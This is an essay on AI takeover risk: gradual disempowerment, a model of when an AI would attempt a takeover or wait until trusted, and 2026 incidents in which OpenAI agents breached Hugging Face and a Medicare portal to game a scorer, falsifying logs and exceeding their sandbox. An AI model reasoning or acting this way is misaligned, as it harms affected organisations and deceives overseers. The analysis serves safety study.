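A government can lose its reasons to listen to people even if no one plans a dictatorship. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how this loss of control could happen.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to do the work. They argue that we hardly notice how much this need protects us because we have never lived without it. If AI did the work instead, people would lose that protection and, with it, much of their ability to steer.

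People mostly get money by working and spend it on what they want. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies therefore do well by making things that people want. If AI became a cheaper substitute for most workers, less of the money would go to people, and companies would have less reason to serve them. A firm that had humans check every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. People might still live comfortably on investments or state benefits while having less and less say in what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid them for land and energy until even necessities became hard to afford.

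Culture has a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas have always needed human believers, so an ideology that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to die out. An idea that AI systems could create and spread among themselves wouldn't have that limit. Kulveit and his co-authors give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, later models learned from the posts, and some of those models took on the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

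States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they may refuse to shoot at their neighbours. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state that runs on AI to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would have less to fear from strikes or protests. Elections might continue, while politicians relied on AI to suggest laws, draft them and interpret existing ones.

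These changes can reinforce each other, and an attempt to fix one may make another worse. For example, if people lost their jobs, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profited from replacing people could also use some of the money to persuade governments and the public to let them continue.

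This outcome could occur without any AI seeking power, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Making each AI faithful to its user would therefore not prevent it, although that is the main thing that would prevent a takeover.

### How capable would the AI have to be?

This argument requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role. That is more demanding than a modest advantage at some important tasks, but it doesn't require superintelligence, because AI can also compete on price. An AI slightly worse than a human accountant would still replace most accountants if it cost a hundredth as much.

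AI's uneven abilities would delay the economic part of the process. As long as companies needed people for some essential work, those people could demand good pay. In a simplified model by Kulveit and his co-authors, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. If this is right, rising wages would be a poor sign of safety, and people might see no reason to act until they had lost most of their bargaining power.

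The political part could happen with less automation. A ruler who wanted to ignore the public would have to replace only enough of the soldiers, police and officials who could refuse an order, and would also need a source of income that didn't depend on the public's cooperation. This makes it more worrying in the near future than the complete replacement of human labour, though robots are still far from being able to police a city.

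### Familiar problems and familiar remedies

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology suggests an objection to all of this, which is that terrorism, arms races, propaganda, unemployment and unaccountable governments are old problems that societies have ways of dealing with. Police watch for people who buy dangerous materials, rival governments sign treaties and install hotlines, and voters can tax the winners of economic change to compensate the losers. On this view, AI gives us more reason to do these things well, but doesn't call for a special theory of existential risk.

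The objection is strong when applied to misuse. Sotos starts from a much gloomier view but reaches a similar conclusion, recommending that the peripheral systems be secured regardless of who or what might misuse them. Governments have begun to do this. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND, quoted in the same article, recommends several layers of defence, including restricted access, screening of materials and detection of misuse, because no single safeguard can be relied on. All of these defences would work against people with or without AI, and against an AI acting alone.

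Familiar remedies could fail if old problems grow large enough, even if the problems don't change in kind. Police can watch a few hundred dangerous people much more closely than a few hundred thousand. They also learn from attacks that succeed, which is tolerable when an attack kills 13 people but not when it kills millions.

Whether people would object matters just as much for gradual disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and his co-authors for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that only make things worse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the process might stop, reverse or go differently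 in different countries.

Jedlička is right that a forecast without a backlash is incomplete. Kulveit and his co-authors do ask whether people would notice and resist, but they mostly discuss why resistance would be hard. A slow process also gives people many chances to step in. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls this kind of reply the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" and treats it as one of three common objections to worrying about existential risk from AI.

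But a backlash could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. If that conflict spread to rival nuclear powers, people could avoid gradual disempowerment but end up in the kind of war that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry about.

The better reply to the claim that the old remedies are enough is that AI might make a terrible government permanent. People have recovered from such governments before, partly because those governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers who could eventually stop cooperating. Strikes, elections and revolutions all depend on that need to some extent. If AI removed it, the usual remedies might no longer work, even if the problem looked familiar.

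Norway is a reason to doubt that this has to happen. It became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that people could protect their influence by writing it into law while governments and companies still depend on them. But Norway's government still taxes its people's wages and relies on them to staff its army, courts and hospitals, so we can't tell from its success whether good institutions would last in a country that didn't need its citizens for any of this.

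## Would an AI with a modest advantage try, and would people stop it?

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI wanting power, but a takeover would require an AI that wanted power and chose to try to seize it. A superintelligence that was certain to win would risk nothing by trying. An AI with a modest advantage would probably lose, and its developers might then delete it or retrain it to pursue other aims. It would have to weigh the attempt against what it could get by cooperating, and might decide not to try.

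### When an attempt pays

Suppose an AI has a chance $p$ of winning. Let $W$ be how well winning would serve its aims, $F$ how well failing would serve them, and $C$ how well cooperating would. The AI gains by trying if

$$pW + (1-p)F > C$$

Say that winning is worth 100 to the AI, failing is worth 0, and cooperating is worth 60 because people let it achieve much of what it wants. Then it gains by trying only if its chance of success, $p$, is above 60%. Now suppose an AI with the same abilities expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different aims, so cooperating is worth only 5. Then $p$ only has to be above 5%, and an attempt with a 6% chance of success would be worth making.

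Weaker AIs are therefore not always more cautious. An AI that is sure to win has a reason to try whenever it prefers winning to cooperating. If it would probably lose, its decision depends much more on how it expects people to treat it.

The value of failing matters too. Rearranging the formula gives

$$p > \frac{C-F}{W-F}$$

If cooperating is worth 5 to the AI and failing is worth 4, it needs only about a 1% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Threatening to delete an AI does little to deter it if its developers were going to delete it anyway. Developers could instead make cooperation worth more, for example by promising to keep old models and run them again later, but the AI would need some reason to believe the promise.

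All of this assumes that the AI estimates its chances correctly. Suppose that 1,000 AIs each have a 5% chance of winning and that cooperating is worth 60 to each, so none of them should try. If one in a hundred wrongly puts its chance above 60%, ten will try anyway. Current models show poor judgement in some areas, so some attempts might come from AIs that had misjudged the situation.

### Most goals don't need the world

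Grace doubts that many AIs would get as far as this calculation. She argues that for most goals, taking over the world would take so much effort that it isn't worth considering. An AI that directs traffic might do the job slightly better if it controlled every government on Earth, but it would gain far more by studying the city's junctions. In the formula, winning would be worth hardly more than cooperating. If cooperating were worth 95 and the attempt used up 10, the AI would lose by trying even if it were certain to win.

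A takeover would also probably take months or years, so it would appeal only to an AI that cared about the more distant future. Grace gives the example of someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess and so shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to invest in playing better. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, and she thinks companies may have little reason to train AIs that do.

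An AI also might not take every opportunity to advance its goal. She uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a goal without consistently maximising anything. Such a system could plan how to increase a supermarket's profits without ever considering a coup, because its training didn't produce that kind of behaviour. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they might prefer rule-following AIs for the same reason.

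This is a good reason to doubt that every misaligned AI would try to take over, but a weaker reason to doubt that one would make smaller grabs for power. Getting more computing power or getting around a monitor is far easier than conquering the world, and could help even with a task due the same day. An AI with only short-term goals could do serious damage in this way.

### Why people might win

If an AI did try, people would have several advantages. The AI would probably make mistakes, and an early failure would show people what it was trying to do. People could then switch off every copy of the model, including copies that had done nothing wrong. They could also use other AIs to look for signs of a plot. An AI from a rival company, with different aims, might gain more by reporting the plot than by joining it, since it would have no guarantee of benefiting if the plot succeeded.

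The post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* claims that a slight but consistent edge would be enough to overcome human resistance. But its main example is a video game in which top players beat average ones at odds of thousands to one, which is not a slight edge.

Karnofsky returned to the question in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he had joined Anthropic, where his wife is president and a co-founder. Asked whether an AI significantly smarter than people would find a takeover easy or hard, he guessed that many of the obstacles would involve coordination, especially between AIs at different companies. His 2022 argument had assumed that the AIs would coordinate. He still thought that people would be in a lot of trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

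He was also interested in the period when AI is only around human level. If people could make takeover very hard or impossible at that stage, they could get useful work out of AIs they didn't fully trust. As in 2023, he hoped they would put some of that work into safety research and use trustworthy AIs to counter rogue ones. He added that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won, so this approach could succeed even if some companies took no precautions.

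Karnofsky rated how well humanity is handling AI at close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 10, but he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people stay reckless. His plan depends on people knowing which AIs are on their side.

### An AI that waits

Early failures would warn us only if an AI tried too soon. The AIs in Karnofsky's 2022 scenario mostly behaved themselves and waited, and in the 2025 interview he suggests that an AI's best strategy might be to do "absolutely nothing" while people come to trust it and put it in charge of more and more. By the time it acted, it might be writing everyone's code, and people would have little chance of stopping it. He thinks such waiting would put people who worry about AI in an almost impossible position, because they would have no bad behaviour to point to.

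Whether waiting makes sense depends on whether the AI expects to be around later. Suppose that it has a 10% chance of winning now and would have an 80% chance in three years, and that failing is worth nothing. Ignoring whatever it gains from cooperating in the meantime, it does better to wait if its chance of lasting that long with its aims intact is more than

$$\frac{10\%}{80\%} = 12.5\%$$

AI companies replace their models often, so a model that expected its successor to have different aims might have less than a 12.5% chance. One that expected its successors to share its aims could wait. Developers therefore face a trade-off. Treating old models well gives them less reason to make a desperate early attempt, but early attempts are the most likely to fail and warn people.

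Waiting is risky for the AI too. Its developers would keep testing it, and might find evidence of its aims or accidentally change those aims while training it for something else. If people used it for safety research, it would have to help them improve the methods that might expose it, or do the work badly and risk being caught.

People could also choose not to rely on it. Grace points out that AIs have a serious disadvantage as employees, because nobody understands them well enough to know their values or predict their behaviour. Even if an AI could do a job as well as a person, an employer who wasn't sure that it could would have a reason to hire the person. Reliance on AI would therefore grow more slowly wherever trust matters. But an AI that was waiting to act would look trustworthy, and every year of good behaviour would make employers less careful.

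### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of this was speculation until 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations. The best-documented case began in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the public internet.

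Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. From the evening of 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the peak of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the board were taking part.

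Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

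Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer, not for money or power. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most joined the attack on a technology company to learn more about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained. If so, the agents broke into the company because of a mistake about their own test, and could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

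Their situation resembled the case where cooperating is worth almost nothing. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it obeyed the rules, so it had little to lose by breaking them. Some agents reasoned much like this. When others asked one of them to risk its task in an experiment that would help the group, it wrote that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero" and that the sacrifice was "rational". But many joined with only a vague hope of finding something useful, which the formula would not predict. Others helped their "peers" even when they expected to gain nothing.

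This is evidence against relying on AIs to report one another. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Searches of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did so.

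The agents' cooperation doesn't tell us much about how AIs with conflicting aims would behave. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Many were looking for a way to fool the same scorer. An OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily. AIs from rival companies might have cooperated much less.

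The incident shows that systems well short of superintelligence can take coordinated action that nobody asked for, on a scale that people would need a large organisation to match. It doesn't show that the systems wanted to take control of anything. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. But their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

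### Warnings that people missed

People had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had begun using an earlier message board during training in May. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using it and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a security test and decided they didn't need to stop the test.

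In early July, the agents used OpenAI's internal software service so heavily that it broke down. Staff investigated, found that someone or something had taken control of the service, and replaced it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood why the agents' communication mattered.

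Luck played a part in ending the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that an unexpected outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

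OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the main intrusion began. A separate alert on 19 July had led its staff to some Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

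There were warnings, as the optimists expected, but OpenAI's staff treated them as separate technical faults. The agents had made little effort to hide from people and had left tens of thousands of messages on the company's own systems. A patient AI trying to avoid notice would have left the staff much less evidence.

The agents had also reached parts of OpenAI's internal systems that would be useful to an AI trying to stay hidden. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. Investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

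The investigation shows how much defenders already depend on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or pieces of words, far too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

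### The Medicare portal

An earlier break-in took much longer to become known. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got past the restrictions and retrieved non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

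OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Government staff saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. These last details became public only in November, when the government released nearly 100 pages of messages.

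| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Number of agents | About 700 | 1 |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July (9 days after the start) | By 12 August (up to 54 days) |
| Affected organisation knew of the intrusion | By 13 July, through its own work | 11 September (84 days), from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI's role became public | 21 July | 24 September |
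| Known harm | Access to production servers, four private code repositories and five test-related datasets | Access to aggregate statistics and internal file names |

The portal held no individual patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's delay was more concerning. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

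At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him describing the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and the company's response as "not good enough". The breach was carried out by a single agent with a dull research task and no instruction to hack anything. This suggests that an agent can misbehave without being part of a swarm or facing an impossible security test, and that ordinary organisations may not notice even an intruder that isn't very skilful.

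### What developers did next

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened at Hugging Face. It blocked the security test on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. A company can therefore shut down a misbehaving model within days if it knows which model is responsible and still controls the computers the model runs on.

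The company also found that its own training had likely contributed to the problem. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work, and some received rewards for it. One copied an answer from a program it was supposed to recreate and got credit for completing the task. If training can teach this habit by accident, better training might remove it. But training could also teach a model to avoid only the kinds of cheating its developers can detect.

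By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search its records for similar behaviour, and it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents. The number of organisations partly reflects how hard the company was looking. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

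Governments have been slower. Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and is considering requiring companies to report security incidents involving AI. It may introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged the company with computer crime, and compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Heavy penalties for such incidents would give companies more reason to take the first warning seriously. They might also give companies more reason to keep quiet about incidents nobody else had noticed, unless the penalties for concealment were even larger.

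Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI plans to add other defences, including closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but it had switched those safeguards off for the test.

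Monitoring of this kind would probably have worked well in July. The agents wrote openly that they were going beyond their task and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they tried to falsify the records of their actions. Monitoring would work less well against an AI that kept its plans out of its written reasoning. It might also give little warning of an AI that did not plan to break the rules until it found others already doing so. One agent at Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside its task, that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded that it should continue.

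## What does a lower bar for danger imply for the size and timing of the risk?

Takeover risk depends on the chance that people build an AI capable enough to be dangerous, the chance that it tries to take over, and the chance that it succeeds. If a modest advantage over people is enough to make an AI dangerous, people will probably build one sooner and are more likely to build one at all. But any single takeover attempt is also more likely to fail.

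### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise of the argument, assuming that any earlier premises are true. The premises all refer to the years before 2070 and concern AI that has advanced capability, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect those plans.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
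| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

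The first and fifth premises depend most on how capable a dangerous AI has to be. If only a superintelligence counted, the first would be less likely, because people might not build one by 2070, but the fifth would be more likely, because people would struggle to contain it. If the first probability halved and the fifth doubled, the overall probability would stay the same. The fourth premise also depends on capability, since a weak system might not be able to do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. The third depends on it insofar as more capable systems are harder to test, and the second and sixth hardly depend on it.

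In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the premises. He calls his numbers unstable. In the original report, he tried low and high values for each premise, and the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises can make the total too low. But most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which may have pushed his estimate up.

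Some of his uncertainty has since shrunk. AI can now out-argue elite debaters in short text conversations, and companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It's debatable whether any current system meets his first premise, because he wanted the AI to more or less fully automate tasks that bring significant power. But suppose that the first two premises were certain and the other four kept their 2021 probabilities:

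$$40\% \times 65\% \times 40\% \times 95\% \approx 9.9\%$$

So even someone sure that capable AI agents are coming could use Carlsmith's other numbers and put the risk at one in ten. The remaining disagreement is about whether safe AI is hard to build and whether people would contain the failures.

### Adding weaker AI to the estimate

A simpler calculation shows what a lower bar does. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that only a superintelligence could take over, that it has a 20% chance of arriving this century, a 30% chance of trying if it arrives, and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk is

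$$20\% \times 30\% \times 90\% = 5.4\%$$

Now suppose that an AI with a modest advantage could also take over. It has an 80% chance of arriving and the same 30% chance of trying, but only a 10% chance of succeeding:

$$80\% \times 30\% \times 10\% = 2.4\%$$

The weaker AI is four times as likely to arrive as the superintelligence but only a ninth as likely to succeed, so it contributes less risk. The two would contribute equally if the weaker AI's chance of success were 22.5%. Its chance of trying might be lower than 30%, since an AI that expected to lose might prefer to cooperate.

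These two risks aren't alternatives. A world that builds a superintelligence will almost certainly have built weaker AI first, so it faces both dangers, one after the other. In this example it has a 97% chance of getting through the first stage, and the superintelligence then has a 27% chance of trying and succeeding. The combined risk is

$$2.4\% + (20\% \times 97\% \times 27\%) \approx 7.6\%$$

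Someone who considered only superintelligence would therefore underestimate the risk by about two percentage points. They would make a bigger mistake about timing. If weaker AI arrived in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040, they might plan to have defences ready twelve years too late.

### Will AI stop near human level?

Some people think a modest advantage hardly matters because AI won't stay at that level for long. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) quote the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's answer, "Yes, but only briefly," to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as people.

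Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose key claims include that "there isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities". In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, they say their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us. How quickly that happens makes little difference to their argument.

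They do think it could happen suddenly, because a small improvement can have a huge effect if it crosses a threshold. They compare this to nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to an average of 0.99 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.01, the reaction runs away. After 1,000 rounds, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004 \quad \text{or} \quad 1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

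AI research might have a similar threshold if AIs became good enough at building better AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to human brains, which have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. Nobody knows exactly what allowed humans to pull so far ahead, so nobody can tell how close AI is to doing the same. They conclude that it would be reckless to wait until AI was slightly better than people at every mental task, because there might be very little time left by then.

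The computer scientist Cal Newport objects in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that Yudkowsky gave an interview without explaining how anyone would build a superintelligence. He compares this to lecturing biologists on how to fence in a cloned tyrannosaur without showing that anyone can clone one. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build one. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this sort of doubt in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* by saying that they know of no principled barrier and that the big companies are trying as hard as they can. Meta, for example, invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run a new superintelligence laboratory. Spending on that scale shows that the companies want to build superintelligence, but not that they will succeed.

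Past progress gives mixed evidence about how long AI might stay near human level, because the length of that stage depends on where you start counting. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children who played with heavy handicaps to beating every human, but only six months to go from never having beaten a professional to being overwhelming champions.

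Experts have expected the period between human-level AI and superintelligence to last for years. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and a 75% chance that it would arrive within thirty. The trend on METR's original chart suggests a faster transition. If the length of the tasks AI can manage doubles every four months, it will grow from an hour to a month in about two and a half years. But METR's newer tests suggest that AI's judgement lags behind its coding, so AI may not pass people at everything at once.

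Yudkowsky and Soares may well be right that no barrier exists at human level. If so, nearly every world in the invented example that built weaker AI would go on to build a superintelligence. If the chance of superintelligence rose from 20% to 80%, the combined risk would rise from 7.6% to about 23%, and weaker AI would account for only a tenth of it. But the weaker systems would still come first. People would have to decide how to respond to the larger danger while those systems were the best available, and a catastrophe during that time could leave people less able to respond.

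### Time to learn

If AI stayed near human level for a long time, people could use that time to prepare. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a gradual scenario in which several decades of near-human AI let researchers test their systems and governments build suitable institutions. Carlsmith thinks increasingly serious failures are plausible, with AIs stealing money or seizing infrastructure before people contain them. Each failure could lead to product recalls, new laws and safety standards, or even international bans. He notes that the United States cut back on nuclear power partly because of high-profile accidents, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

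He also describes how this process could break down. AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn much from one failure before the next. Or safe ways of building AI might cost more or work less well than risky ones, so cautious companies would fall behind. People might then see the failures getting worse without fixing their cause.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. A ten-year delay would then reduce the risk to about 40%. He calls these estimates very uncertain. He also expects safety research to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. This is a good reason to value a period of limited AI, which would give researchers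 real systems to experiment on.

But time spent with dangerous AI has a cost too. McAleese uses a distinction of Bostrom's between *state risks*, which build up for as long as people stay in a vulnerable situation, and *step risks*, which come with a single event. The chance of an asteroid strike is a state risk. Creating the first superintelligence is a step risk, because it soon either goes badly or produces a system that can protect people from other dangers. If a modest advantage is enough to make AI dangerous, the long period before superintelligence becomes a state risk. Suppose that weaker AI had a 0.5% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe. Over 20 years, the total would be

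$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

If people learned enough to cut the yearly risk by a tenth each year, the total risk would be only about 4%, and it would never rise much above 5% however long the period lasted. A long period of limited AI therefore makes people safer only if they learn from it.

Institutions might not learn quickly enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the past century of technological progress happens in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response to one Soviet ultimatum. AI could speed up research that much, but parliaments, courts and the people in them would still work at roughly their present speed. Ten years of warning would then be much less useful than it is today.

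One of the main disagreements among experts is whether people can recover from a failure. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible. The two agree about what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can correct their mistakes. LeCun expects countermeasures, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks other AIs' attempts to manipulate its user, the way a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy replies that complex software always has bugs, and that an existential risk allows no second chance.

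If the bar for danger is lower, LeCun is more likely to be right about the early failures, because weak systems would cause most of them and people could usually switch those systems off. But surviving those failures wouldn't refute Yampolskiy's claim, which is about AI that keeps improving and eventually changes itself.

### Checkpoints and carelessness

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues, considers the claim that people will have several chances to intervene. They could refuse to build dangerous AI, keep control of its chips and electricity, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep AI away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and his colleagues find only the first option promising. They argue that once a superintelligence existed, it could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and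 copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down.

This reply is convincing only if the AI is a superintelligence. An AI with a modest advantage would have much more trouble getting past the later checkpoints, especially its dependence on people for electricity and repairs. But the first checkpoint is weaker than Swoboda and his co-authors assumed. If a modest advantage is enough, people may already have built dangerous AI, or may build it before they realise it's dangerous.

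The paper also argues that companies probably wouldn't stop in time, since none of the leading ones joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. OpenAI did halt work on a family of models in July 2026, but only after the models had attacked another company.

Another popular argument holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so we should work on those failings and needn't spend much on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and his co-authors reply in part that people would probably get only one chance with a superintelligence. People might get several chances with weaker AI, which makes ordinary competence more valuable. For example, OpenAI's staff might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if they had treated the June alert as more than a technical fault.

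The same incident also supports the paper's reply that we may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which human mistakes matter most. Someone who had thought about how AIs might coordinate against people would have been more likely to see why the agents' messages mattered.

### How small a risk deserves serious concern?

People already take precautions against chances much smaller than 2.4%. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, although many such accidents would kill few people or none. A 1% chance that everyone alive today will die is an expected loss of more than 80 million lives. Some philosophers think the stakes are far higher because extinction would also prevent all future generations, but the case for concern doesn't depend on this view.

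Multiplying a small probability by a vast loss can also lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose that a stranger threatens to kill $10^{30}$ people by magic unless you give him your wallet. Even if the chance that he can do it is only $10^{-20}$, the expected loss is

$$10^{-20} \times 10^{30} = 10^{10}$$

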